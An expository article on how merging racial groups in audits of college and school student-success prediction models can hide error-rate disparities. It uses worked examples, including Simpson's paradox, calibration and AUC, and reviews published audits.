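If only some federal surveys change their categories, researchers who combine surveys may still have to merge groups. EdTrust, an organisation that campaigns for racial equity in schools, urged the Education Department to use the same categories in all its data collections because researchers often combine data from several of them. If one file has a Middle Eastern category and another counts Middle Eastern pupils as White, a researcher who joins the two has to merge the Middle Eastern and White groups again.

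### What the 2026 civil rights data left out

A 2026 release of federal data illustrates the difference between collecting data and publishing it. Since 1968, the U.S. Department of Education has surveyed public schools on topics such as enrolment and access to educational programmes. According to the department's *Background Information* on this survey, the Civil Rights Data Collection, schools break down most of the figures by race or ethnicity, sex, disability and whether pupils are learning English. The survey doesn't cover colleges, but it is a major source on students' schooling before college.

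The department planned to publish the figures for 2023–24 by the end of 2025. K-12 Dive reported that it released them on 31 August 2026, without the analysis tools that usually help the public use them. The release also lacked a summary of the main findings. In NPR's *Federal civil rights data about students is finally out*, Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under two Democratic presidents, said the department had not made the data "usable for somebody's mom". Maithreyi Gopalan, a researcher at the University of Oregon, was using a program hundreds of pages long to analyse the files.

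Anyone with the skill to extract the racial breakdowns could still do so. By October, Mehta (2026) had reported in *5 things civil rights data says about public schools* that racial disparities remained stark. In November, *Look Again* (Gopalan, Frankenberg and Morgan, 2026) found inequities in discipline and access to advanced courses. Parents without help from analysts like these would struggle to compare their own school with nearby schools.

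Errors in raw files can also distort rates more for small groups than for large ones. Schools report their own figures, and past releases have contained errors. Sawchuk and Stone (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Releases Data on Schools’ Racial Disparities Months Late*, explain that *Education Week* would not print any numbers until it had checked the files. A typing error that adds five suspensions would raise the rate by one percentage point for a group of 500 White pupils, but by 50 points for a group of ten Native American pupils.

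The department did withhold all the figures that schools had reported on nonbinary pupils, citing a January 2025 executive order that recognises only two sexes. K-12 Dive notes that these figures included breakdowns by race. Researchers therefore can't check whether schools punish Black nonbinary pupils more often than White ones. Gopalan said she had never before seen the survey's data withheld because of an executive order; the usual reasons were errors or poor quality.

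The 2025–26 survey no longer includes the nonbinary category. Seth Galanter, a former official in the civil rights office, considers it worse to hide data that schools have already gathered than to stop gathering them. Hiding data is certainly more wasteful, but a later administration could still publish the hidden figures for 2023–24, while nobody can recover data that schools never collected.

### A shared history of exclusion

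The remaining defence of combining Black, Hispanic and Native American people is that they have been in a similar position relative to White people. American institutions excluded all three groups for generations, and many colleges still enrol fewer people from them than their share of the population would suggest.

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) offers some support for combining groups. Benthall and Haynes object to treating race as a neutral label, like a postcode, because they see racial categories as ranks in a social hierarchy. If rank matters most, it makes sense to ask how a model treats the people whom institutions have ranked low. An auditor who treats seven groups as unrelated might miss that the model is least accurate for all those with a history of exclusion.

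Hanna and colleagues start from similar premises but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), they criticise methods that treat racial groups as interchangeable, because each group has faced its own form of oppression. Slavery and segregation, the seizure of tribal land, and restrictions on immigrants are all forms of exclusion, but their effects differ. A model that relies on high-school grades may make different kinds of error for a student from a segregated city and a student from a remote reservation.

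Combining groups that share a history of exclusion is justified when the question is about all of them together. A college can reasonably count them together, for example, to find what share of its places goes to students from excluded groups. But combining them is not justified when the question is whether a model works for each student it scores. Their common history is a good reason to check the model on all these groups, but only separate results can show whether it makes the same errors for each one.

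Whether combining groups is justified also depends on what the category is for. Colleges that use the term "underrepresented" seldom say whether they mean "few in number here" or "historically excluded". Under the first meaning, the groups included should change from one programme to the next, since Asian students may be well represented at a university as a whole but rare in its teacher-training programme. Asian Americans could also qualify under the second, because American law barred most Chinese immigration for decades.

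### Choosing categories for the setting

Abdu and colleagues accept that different settings may call for different groups, but they want each researcher to explain why the chosen groups matter in that setting. Belitz and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing categories*, argue that fairness research concentrates on a few legally protected categories, such as race and gender, and so overlooks other parts of people's identities. They propose surveying and interviewing students, building categories from the answers, and then using the usual fairness measures to find which groups the software serves badly. If it serves a group badly, they say, the developers should improve the software or not use it.

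At a college with many commuters, students might distinguish in the interviews between those who work nights and those who don't, or between those who live with their parents and those who have children. An audit by race alone would miss an error that affected night workers of every race. Renee Restivo Rivera, the bar manager who missed her study sessions, might identify more with such a category than with "underrepresented minority".

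Researchers studying software that teaches maths and estimates whether pupils are bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating asked pupils to describe themselves in their own words, then formed groups from the replies. According to the study's abstract, the confusion detector worked less well for girls than for boys, and less well for West African pupils, whom a federal form would normally count simply as Black. Several detectors also performed differently depending on how pupils described themselves as learners, which no official form records. Performance did not differ by pupils' sense of their own competence.

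This approach requires interviews, which take time, and each college would end up with its own categories, which would make colleges hard to compare. Finer groups are also smaller, which brings back the problem of small numbers. A college could also choose categories that suit its own interests, though it could guard against this by choosing the groups before it sees the model's errors and by reporting the standard racial groups as well.

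## How does averaging over several groups hide a disparity?

The error rate for a combined category is a weighted average of the rates for its subgroups. A model can therefore have a much higher error rate for one subgroup than for the comparison group while the combined rate looks normal. The smaller the subgroup, the larger the disparity the average can hide.

### Where the weights come from

To find the false negative rate of a combined category, an auditor adds up the false negatives in all the subgroups and divides by the total number of successful students. Each subgroup's false negatives equal its own rate multiplied by its number of successful students, so:

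combined rate = (group 1's rate × its share of successful students) + (group 2's rate × its share) + …

The shares add up to 100%, so the combined rate can't be higher than the highest subgroup rate or lower than the lowest.

Other measures work in the same way but with different weights. For the false positive rate, the weights are shares of unsuccessful students, because only they can be false positives. For the share predicted to succeed, they are shares of all students. Suppose a college's combined category contains 1,800 students:

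| | Hispanic | Black | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Did not graduate | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Weight in the false negative rate | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Weight in the false positive rate | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Weight in the share predicted to succeed | 72.2% | 19.4% | 8.3% |

Native American students count more than twice as much in the combined false positive rate as in the combined false negative rate. A group that graduates at a lower rate than the rest of its category always has a smaller weight in the combined false negative rate than its share of students. This is a problem because the false negative rate would show whether the model underrates capable students from that group. The effect is smaller with real graduation rates. In the data that Gándara and colleagues used, 55.9% of Black students and 63.3% of Hispanic students earned a bachelor's degree.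 In a category with equal numbers of each, Black students would have 47% of the weight in the false negative rate and 55% in the false positive rate.

### An audit that finds almost no gap

Suppose that the model's false negative rate is 12% for the comparison group at this college, and that its errors in the combined category are as follows:

| | Successful students | False negatives | False negative rate | Gap to comparison group |
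|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 800 | 80 | 10% | −2 points |
| Black | 150 | 30 | 20% | +8 points |
| Native American | 50 | 14 | 28% | +16 points |
| Combined category | 1,000 | 124 | 12.4% | +0.4 points |

The model wrongly predicted failure for 44 of the 200 Black and Native American graduates. At the comparison group's rate, it would have done so for 24. But an auditor who saw only the bottom row would probably conclude that the model treats underrepresented students like everyone else.

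Most of the disparity disappears because the two groups are small and Hispanic students make up four-fifths of the graduates. If the Hispanic rate had been 12%, the same as the comparison group's, the combined rate would have been 14%, and the two groups' gaps of 8 and 16 points would have shrunk to a combined gap of 2 points.

The rest of the reduction, from 2 points to 0.4, comes from cancellation. The model made 16 fewer errors for Hispanic students than it would have made at the comparison group's rate, which offsets most of the 20 extra errors for the other two groups. The remaining four errors, among 1,000 graduates, make up the 0.4-point gap. The lower error rate for Hispanic students improves the figure that the college reports for all three groups without reducing the errors for Black and Native American students.

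### How large a gap can a small group have?

If all the other subgroups have the same false negative rate as the comparison group, the combined gap equals the small group's gap multiplied by its share of the combined group's successful students. If that share is 5%, the small group's gap is 20 times the combined gap. An auditor who ignores combined gaps of up to 1 percentage point would therefore not investigate even if the false negative rate were 32% for the small group and 12% for the comparison group.

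The hidden gap can be even larger if the model does slightly better for the other subgroups than for the comparison group:

| Group's share of successful students | Largest hidden gap if the other subgroups match the comparison group | Largest hidden gap if their rate is 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 3 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 9 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 39 points |
| 1% | 88 points | 88 points |

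(The last row stops at 88 points because a rate can't exceed 100%.)

In the extreme case, the model could predict failure for all 50 Native American graduates. If it also made 70 errors among the other 950 graduates, a rate of 7.4%, the combined rate would be 12% and the auditor would find no gap.

### Errors in opposite directions

Averaging can hide a disparity even when the groups are the same size, because opposite differences cancel out. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A model gives a positive prediction to every Black man and every white woman, but to no Black woman or white man. Half of each race and half of each gender receive a positive prediction, so separate audits by race and by gender would both find statistical parity.

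This is called "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result, but it can happen unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar, if less extreme, disparities after applying standard methods to real data. A student-outcome model could easily produce one because Black women graduate at a much higher rate than Black men. If the model exaggerated that difference, it would overestimate the women's graduation rate and underestimate the men's, but its predicted rate for Black students as a whole might look accurate.

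### The comparison group is an average too

The 12% in the example might itself be an average of two groups. Suppose the comparison group has 800 White graduates with a false negative rate of 13.5% and 200 Asian graduates with a rate of 6%. The combined category's rate of 12.4% is 1.1 points lower than the White rate and 6.4 points higher than the Asian rate. Reporting only the 0.4-point gap between 12.4% and 12% hides both differences. Gándara and colleagues used a comparison group that merged White and Asian students, and one model had a false negative rate of 12% for White students and 6% for Asian students.

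Gándara and colleagues also compared each group with all the other students. This keeps the group separate but combines the rest. When an auditor compares Black students with everyone else, "everyone else" includes Hispanic students. If the model makes many errors for both groups, the errors for Hispanic students raise the comparison group's error rate, so the gap looks smaller.

Merging outcomes can also distort an audit. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) used data on students who had dropped out, graduated or were still enrolled, and grouped them by gender and by whether they were international. When the model predicted all three outcomes, the rate at which it predicted a given outcome differed between groups by as much as 48 points. When they merged the predictions into "dropout" and "everything else",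 the difference fell to 39 points. Part of that fall is automatic, because 48 is the largest of the differences for the three outcomes, while 39 is the difference for dropout alone. Merging can also exaggerate a disparity. A model they trained only to separate enrolled students from the rest had a 40-point gap in accuracy between groups, compared with 24 points for the three-outcome model.

### When the mix of students changes

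A combined rate can change even if the model's accuracy for every subgroup stays the same. Suppose the next year's 1,000 graduates in the combined category are 600 Hispanic, 300 Black and 100 Native American students. With the same subgroup rates of 10%, 20% and 28%, the combined rate rises from 12.4% to 14.8%. The college might conclude that its model had become less fair, even though only the mix of subgroups among the graduates had changed.

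The combined rate can even move in the opposite direction from every rate inside it. Suppose the college improves its model between the two years:

| | Graduates, year 1 | False negative rate, year 1 | Graduates, year 2 | False negative rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 800 | 10% | 600 | 9% |
| Black | 150 | 20% | 300 | 18% |
| Native American | 50 | 28% | 100 | 26% |
| Combined category | 1,000 | 12.4% | 1,000 | 13.4% |

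The model improved for all three groups, but the combined rate got worse. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can also mislead anyone who compares two colleges. If the two halves of the table described different colleges, the second college's model would be better for every group but have a worse combined rate.

The best-known case is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, which suggested discrimination against women. But women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments the paper shows. The combined figures hid this because men and women had applied to the departments in different proportions.

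Simpson's paradox cannot occur when the two averages use the same weights, as *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) expresses mathematically. If the college has each group's separate rate, it can therefore avoid the reversal by applying the first year's weights to the second year's rates. The result is 11.2% (80% of 9%, plus 15% of 18%, plus 5% of 26%), so the model improved by 1.2 points for a fixed mix of students.

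Pooling data from several places can hide a disparity too. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) tested software that outlines breast tumours on scans from four sets of patients, and counted the best quarter of outlines as high quality. Across all the patients, the share of high-quality outlines differed by 3 percentage points between ethnic groups, but within one set it differed by 10. Some of the increase may be due to chance, since each set contains fewer patients. A university system that pools data from its campuses could likewise miss a disparity at one of them.

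### What a combined gap proves

Suppose again that the comparison group is a single group with one rate. If every subgroup had that rate, the combined category would have it too. A gap in the combined rate therefore proves that at least one subgroup has a gap in the same direction that is at least as large, but it doesn't identify which one. In the first example, a combined rate of 16% could mean that all three groups have a rate of 16%, or that Hispanic students have the same 12% rate as the comparison group and the other two groups have a rate of 32%.

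If a combined group has the same rate as the comparison group, every subgroup may have that rate, or some may have higher rates and others lower ones. Equal overall rates therefore don't show whether any particular subgroup differs from the comparison group.

An auditor who also knows the groups' sizes can rule out some error rates. If the combined rate is 12%, a group that makes up 80% of the graduates can't have a rate above 15%, because its errors alone would then exceed the total. But a group that makes up 12% or less could have any rate from 0% to 100%. Knowing the sizes therefore helps least with small groups, whose errors the average is most likely to hide.

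If the comparison group also combines several groups, a gap between the two combined groups shows only that some group in one differs from some group in the other.

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves that merging groups never widens the largest gap in rates. A merged group's rate is an average of the rates inside it, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) uses the same reasoning for a different fairness measure. In the first paper's invented admissions data, grouping applicants by both race and gender gives a highest rejection rate 4.5 times the lowest (31% and 7%), while grouping them only by gender reduces the ratio to 1.3 (22% and 17%). An auditor who finds equal rates in the larger groups therefore still has to check the smallest ones, though starting with the smallest and finding equal rates there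 would make the larger check unnecessary. Chance also affects the rates of the smallest groups the most.

An audit that finds no disparity is therefore hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests methods for auditing medical risk models, gives three possible explanations for such a result: there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small for the test to detect anything. The result looks the same in all three cases, and with a combined category it would also look the same if the subgroups' errors had cancelled out.

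### Calibration in the category but not in its groups

Averaging can make a model's probabilities look accurate as well. Suppose the model gives 1,000 students in the combined category a 70% chance of graduating, and exactly 700 of them graduate. For the category as a whole, the model is perfectly calibrated at that probability. The separate results could still be these:

| | Students given a 70% chance | Graduated | Actual rate |
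|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 750 | 555 | 74% |
| Black | 250 | 145 | 58% |
| Combined category | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The model underestimates the Hispanic students' graduation rate by 4 percentage points and overestimates the Black students' rate by 12. If advisers contact every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 65%, they won't contact these 250 Black students, although only 58% of them will graduate. With a calibrated model, advisers would contact them.

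*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a cruder way for a model to pass a calibration test. If 55% of the students in a category graduate, the model can give every student in that category a 55% chance of graduating. It is then perfectly calibrated for the category but can't distinguish the strongest students from the weakest. The paper proposes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated for every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of simple rules can pick out from the data. One such rule might select Black students who attend part-time.

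They also warn against treating every difference in error rates as discrimination. In their example, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were accurate. Yet on the days that turned out sunny, the forecast chance of rain had been 80% in the first city and only 20% in the second. The 16-point gap for Native American students in the first example might have arisen in the same way, from a calibrated model and a low graduation rate, though the errors would harm those students just as much.

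*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal world. An auditor needs separate results for each group to find a disparity, but also needs to know more about how it arose before deciding whether the model is unfair.

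### Why a combined AUC is not an average

Many researchers summarise a model's accuracy with the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen successful student a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A value of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 means it ranks them no better than chance.

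When AUC is computed for a combined category, some of the pairs of students it compares come from two different subgroups. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) proves that the combined AUC is a weighted average over every type of pair, including these mixed ones. An average of the subgroups' own AUCs leaves out the mixed pairs, so it generally differs from the combined AUC.

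In an exaggerated example, groups A and B have 100 students each, and 80 students graduate in group A and 20 in group B. The model gives everyone in group A a higher score than anyone in group B, but assigns scores at random within each group.

| Graduate from | Non-graduate from | Share of all pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 16% | 50% |
| Group A | Group B | 64% | 100% |
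| Group B | Group A | 4% | 0% |
| Group B | Group B | 16% | 50% |

The model uses only each student's group to make predictions, so its AUC within each group is 0.5, but its combined AUC is 0.80. The combined AUC is higher than both subgroup AUCs, which can't happen with a false negative rate. Unless it is exactly 1, a high combined AUC therefore doesn't show that the model ranks students well in even one subgroup.

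Separate AUCs for each subgroup don't show how the model ranks members of one group against members of another. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) trained a model on data about criminal defendants. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so it seemed slightly better for Black defendants. But the probability that it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently was 0.604. With the races reversed, the probability was 0.813.

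If a college ranks all its students together to decide whom to help, it needs to check these mixed pairs as well. The Brier score doesn't involve pairs. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Sudjianto and Liu point out that the combined Brier score is a weighted average of the subgroup scores. This makes it easier to break down than the AUC, but it also means the combined score can hide a small group's poor score, just as the combined false negative rate does.

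### Aggregation bias is a different problem

The term "aggregation bias" refers to a fault in the model itself rather than in how an auditor measures it. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use it for cases in which developers fit one model to groups whose inputs relate to the outcome in different ways. In their example, a common blood test for diabetes means different things in different ethnic groups. They classify the use of overall figures that hide a subgroup's poor results as "evaluation bias".

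Suppose a combined category has 800 students from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group live with their parents. In group A, 80% of those who live with their parents graduate, compared with 60% of the others. In group B the rates are the other way round. A model that knows where students live but not which group they belong to will learn the average pattern:

| | Predicted chance of graduating | Actual rate, group A | Actual rate, group B |
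|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with parents | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Lives elsewhere | 64% | 60% | 80% |

The predictions are off by 4 points for group A and by 16 for group B, because the larger group has more influence on what the model learns. At a threshold of 70%, the model predicts failure for everyone who lives elsewhere. Its false negative rate is 43% for group A and 57% for group B. If the auditor then merges the groups, the combined rate is 46%, which hides the disparity that the merged model created.

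Auditing the groups separately would reveal the gap in false negative rates but wouldn't correct the predictions. An auditor who compared only the average predicted chance of graduating with the actual graduation rate would still find nothing wrong, because both are 70% in each group. A combined audit can also hide a disparity in a model that has no aggregation bias, for example when the college's records are less complete for one group.

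*How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of credit scoring, gives two remedies for aggregation bias: fit a separate model for each group, or include group membership in one model that is flexible enough to use it. A simple logistic regression that only adds a term for group B is not flexible enough, because it can raise or lower the predictions for everyone in the group but must treat living with parents as an advantage in both groups or in neither. Separate models avoid this problem but have less data to learn from, which is a serious drawback for a group of 200.

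The label a model receives also has to distinguish the groups. Yu and colleagues tested dropout models with and without four personal characteristics, including whether the student belonged to an underrepresented minority. Adding all four made the predictions only marginally fairer. But a single label for all underrepresented students doesn't distinguish Black from Hispanic students, so the test doesn't show whether separate labels would have helped more.

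## What appears when student-success models are checked group by group?

An average can hide a large disparity, depending on the students and the model. Gándara and colleagues tested this most directly by auditing the same models twice, once with the racial groups separate and once with them merged. Their published error rates differ more between White and Asian students than between Black and Hispanic students, so merging hides the most disparity between White and Asian students, whom auditors seldom compare. Other researchers used only a combined category or compared only two groups.

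### The same models, audited both ways

Gándara and colleagues used a national survey, the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, and kept only the students who had attended a four-year college. They had data on 15,244 students before deleting records with missing answers. They used 27 predictors, including grades, family background and high school features, to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree.

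They trained four common types of model: a decision tree, a random forest (which combines many trees), logistic regression and a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates graduates from non-graduates). In each of 30 rounds, they trained the models on a random 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, keeping the mix of races and outcomes constant. On average, the models correctly predicted the outcomes of 77% of the test students.

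The first four rows below give the results they reported for the random forest. The last two rows are approximate values calculated from the others.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a bachelor's degree | 56% | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| Predicted to earn one | 60% | 61% | 84% | 89% |
| False negative rate | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |
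| Graduated, among those predicted to succeed | 76% | 83% | 77% | 78% |
| Graduated, among those predicted to fail | 26% | 34% | 47% | 37% |

The model was more than three times as likely to predict failure for Hispanic graduates as for Asian graduates. The gaps were even wider among students who did not graduate. The model predicted success for about two-thirds of White non-graduates but only a third of Black non-graduates.

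The random forest makes errors about equally often for each group, but the kind of error differs. The rates in the table imply that its predictions were correct for roughly 75% of Black students, 76% of Hispanic and Asian students, and 73% of White students. Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true for students who graduate but not for all students together.

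Much of the disparity comes from overestimating how many White and Asian students will earn degrees. The model predicted degrees for 84% of White students when 72% earned one, and its rate for Asian students was 16 percentage points too high. The predicted rate was only 4 points too high for Black students and 2 points too low for Hispanic students. An early-warning system with these errors would mostly fail to flag White and Asian students who were going to drop out.

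### How much does merging hide?

Gándara and colleagues write that "aggregate results mask substantial differences". Their rates make it possible to check this, given the size of each group. In an earlier paper on the same survey, Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, give the shares of students at four-year colleges as 66% White, 11% Asian, 10% Black and 8% Hispanic. With those weights, the merged categories look like this:

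| | Black and Hispanic together | White and Asian together | Gap between Black and Hispanic | Gap between White and Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 20% | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| False positive rate | 31% | 66% | 5 points | 8 points |
| Graduated, among those predicted to succeed | 79% | 77% | 7 points | Almost none |

(The calculation leaves out multiracial students, whom Gándara and colleagues include in their own merged category, because they quote no error rates for them.)

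The combined false negative rate of 20% is close to the separate rates for Black and Hispanic students. The comparison category's 11% is close to the White rate, because White students are the large majority, but it is nearly double the Asian rate. An auditor who saw only the merged figures would find a 9-point gap. The gaps between individual groups range from 7 points, between Black and White students, to 15 points, between Hispanic and Asian students.

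The case for separating Black and Hispanic students is stronger when auditors measure how often predictions of success come true. Among students predicted to succeed, about 83% of Hispanic students and 76% of Black students did. Merging the two groups gives 79%, slightly better than the comparison category, so a combined audit would suggest that these predictions are a little more reliable for underrepresented students, even though they are a little less reliable for Black students. Gándara and colleagues didn't report this measure, but it supports their conclusion better than the error rates they did report.

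The paper's own example concerns statistical parity. All four types of model predicted success less often for Black students than for Hispanic students. The difference was especially clear for logistic regression and the support vector machine, but only 1 point for the random forest. Hispanic students did graduate at a rate 7 points higher than Black students, so a model with a larger difference may describe the two groups more accurately than the random forest does.

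Both papers compare each group with all the other students combined, which makes White students look almost average. The random forest's false negative rate was 12% for White students and about 14% for the other three groups together. The two rates are close because the low rate for Asian students offsets the high rates for Black and Hispanic students.

The results for smaller groups were also less stable. The gaps for White students hardly changed between random splits, while those for Black and Hispanic students varied much more. Even with no missing data, a test set would have contained at most about 250 Hispanic students, about 90 of whom did not graduate. Anahideh and colleagues found that some survey variables were missing for up to a third of students, so the actual test sets were smaller. Repeating the split 30 times averages out chance differences between splits, but every split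 draws on the same few hundred students.

Pacific Islander and Native American students remain invisible even in this audit. Gándara and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's racial categories are "severely limited".

### One label for a third of the students

Yu and colleagues had many more students, both on campus and online, but recorded race only as underrepresented or not. About a third of the students in each setting were underrepresented. They tested their models on the students who entered in autumn 2018, so the combined category would have contained nearly 5,000 of the 14,275 residential students and about 2,300 of the 6,939 online students. With this many students, the researchers could almost certainly have reported the larger groups separately.

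Among the 2018 entrants, the dropout rates were:

| | Underrepresented | White and Asian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 16.8% | 13.7% | 3.1 points |
| Online | 46.6% | 42.4% | 4.2 points |

(The paper also lists overall rates of 16.9% and 40.7%, but these match the full sample rather than the 2018 entrants, so they fall outside the range of the two groups.)

Yu and colleagues then trained each model with and without four protected attributes: gender, underrepresented status, financial need and whether the student's parents had been to college. Accuracy for residential students was 83.9% either way. For online students, it was 75.8% with the attributes and 75.6% without them. The share of dropouts that the models identified changed by no more than 0.2 points, and the gaps between groups did not change significantly.

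The attributes slightly changed the order in which the models ranked students by risk. When Yu and colleagues added them, underrepresented residential students moved down the list by 23 places on average, and other students moved up by 13. In a list of more than 14,000, the shift was too small to change many predictions. Among online students, the two groups barely moved relative to each other.

A single label for underrepresented students therefore added almost nothing, but separate labels might have added more. Suppose that four-fifths of the underrepresented residential students had a dropout rate of 14%, almost the same as White and Asian students, and the rest had a rate of 28%. The average would be 16.8%, the rate Yu and colleagues observed. A model given only the combined label would estimate that underrepresented students are about 3 points more likely to drop out than White and Asian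 students. Its estimate would be about 3 points too high for the larger part of the category and 11 points too low for the smaller part. Separate labels could correct both errors.

Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for their result, and the combined racial and ethnic label limits both. They found that the four attributes together explained very little of the variation in dropout, but one of the four was the combined label. They also checked whether the other features already revealed the attributes, which would make adding them redundant, and found that only gender could be predicted to any real extent. They did not test whether grades, test scores and courses would reveal that a student was Black rather than Hispanic.

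### Equal accuracy and unequal errors in school maths

Jeong and colleagues merged Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils in a study of school maths. Their main data came from a national survey of more than 20,000 pupils at 940 high schools. They predicted whether each pupil would score in the top half in ninth grade, without telling the model the pupil's race. Their random forest was equally accurate for both categories:

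| | White and Asian | Black, Hispanic and Native American |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Scored in the top half | 57% | 38% |
| Predicted to do so | 58.0% | 34.7% |
| False negative rate | 20.9% | 37.1% |
| False positive rate | 30.4% | 17.6% |

The real difference in results was 19 points, but the model predicted 23. In a second dataset, from ten private middle schools, the gap in false negative rates was smaller, with 27.6% for the merged category and 20.5% for White and Asian pupils. The test set from these schools contained only about 130 pupils from each category.

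Jeong and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the national data. When they removed low-scoring pupils from the merged category to make the two groups' success rates more similar, the gap in false negative rates fell from 16.2 points to 11.4. In a separate test, they kept all the pupils but removed the five features that best revealed race: the pupil's first language, family income, and a parent's marital status, education and occupation. This reduced the gap to 11.0 points. Differences in success rates and indirect information about race both seem to contribute, but neither explains the whole gap.

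The improvement of about 5 points is an average, and the merged category makes it hard to tell which pupils benefited. A school would want to know this before deciding which features to remove. First language probably reveals more about Hispanic pupils than about Black pupils, so removing it may have reduced errors mainly for Hispanic pupils. Parents' marital status might matter more for another group. The test set included 1,486 pupils from the merged category, probably enough to check at least the Black and Hispanic pupils separately.

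Jeong and colleagues varied the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils in the training set from none to all, keeping its size the same. As the share rose, the model predicted poor outcomes more often for all pupils. False negative rates climbed from about 20% to about 50%, while accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points. The gap between the two categories was smallest when the model was trained only on White and Asian pupils.

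This happened because a smaller share of pupils in the merged category scored in the top half, so a training set with more of them had a lower success rate. A model trained on that set behaved as if it had a higher threshold for predicting success. If Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils had different success rates, the mix of these groups would have a similar effect. Two schools with the same share of underrepresented pupils could then have models with quite different thresholds in effect.

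### Audits that kept the groups apart

In *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker studied 14,706 full-time students who entered a large public university in the southern United States between 2006 and 2012. The six-year graduation rate was 44.5% for White students, 44.0% for Hispanic students, 38.5% for Black students and 61.7% for Asian students. The usual merger would have been particularly misleading in this sample. Merging Black, Hispanic and Native American students and comparing them with White and Asian students combined would have produced a gap of 7 points, even though Hispanic students, the largest group in the merged category, were only half a point behind White students.

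Anderson and colleagues trained five models on data from each student's first year, excluding race and gender, and compared the errors for each group with those for everyone else. White students had significantly more false positives and fewer false negatives in all five models, by about 2 to 4 points. Hispanic students had significantly more false negatives in the two models based on decision trees, by 2 and 3 points. None of the differences for Black students were statistically significant.

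In the random forest, the excess of false negatives was nearly the same for Hispanic students (3.0 points) and Black students (2.5 points). The sample contained 3,805 Hispanic students and 2,092 Black students, so a difference of a given size was easier to detect among Hispanic students. The separate results for each group therefore don't support the conclusion that the models underestimated Hispanic students but not Black students.

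The largest differences were for the 44 Native American students, whose false positive rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than other students'. The test set would have included only about nine of them, so one student could account for the whole difference. The sample had 22 Pacific Islander students. Anderson and colleagues publish results for both groups but warn against drawing conclusions from them.

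They also trained a separate model for each group, and no group got better predictions from its own model. For Black students, the AUC of the logistic regression was 0.830 when it was trained on all students and 0.805 when it was trained only on Black students. For Asian students, the figures were 0.766 and 0.710. The strongest predictors were first-year grades and completed credits, which may well predict graduation in much the same way for every group. If so, training one model for all students causes little harm, although checking it with one combined figure still could.

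A more recent audit shows how a combined label could cancel out differences inside a model. At the testing company ACT, Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, studied 4,711 students from the high-school class of 2021 at ten public universities in a southern state. The models predicted whether a student would average at least a C in the first year. In the version that used high-school grades, ACT scores, race and other background information, the adjustments for race were as follows, relative to similar White students:

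| | Adjustment in the model | Students in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.31 | 445 |
| Native American, Native Hawaiian or multiracial | −0.40 | 183 |
| Hispanic | +0.37 | 334 |
| Asian | +0.51 | 91 |

A Black student's odds of a C average were about 27% lower, and a Hispanic student's about 45% higher, than those of a White student with the same grades, test score, gender, family income and type of school. If Sanchez had used one label for the first three rows, the model's adjustment would have been roughly −0.1, the average of the three weighted by number of students, and race would have seemed hardly to matter. Each adjustment is uncertain on its own, but the difference of 0.68 between the Black and Hispanic adjustments is probably too large to be due to chance.

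Sanchez then compared each group's results with those of White students and treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. Only Black students' results fell outside that range. For example, two of the three models that included race gave Black students markedly fewer false positives. The most complete of these models correctly predicted outcomes for 69% of Black students, compared with 83% of all students. Because Hispanic students' results were within the range on every measure, combining the two groups would have made the disparity look smaller and seem to affect Hispanic students too.

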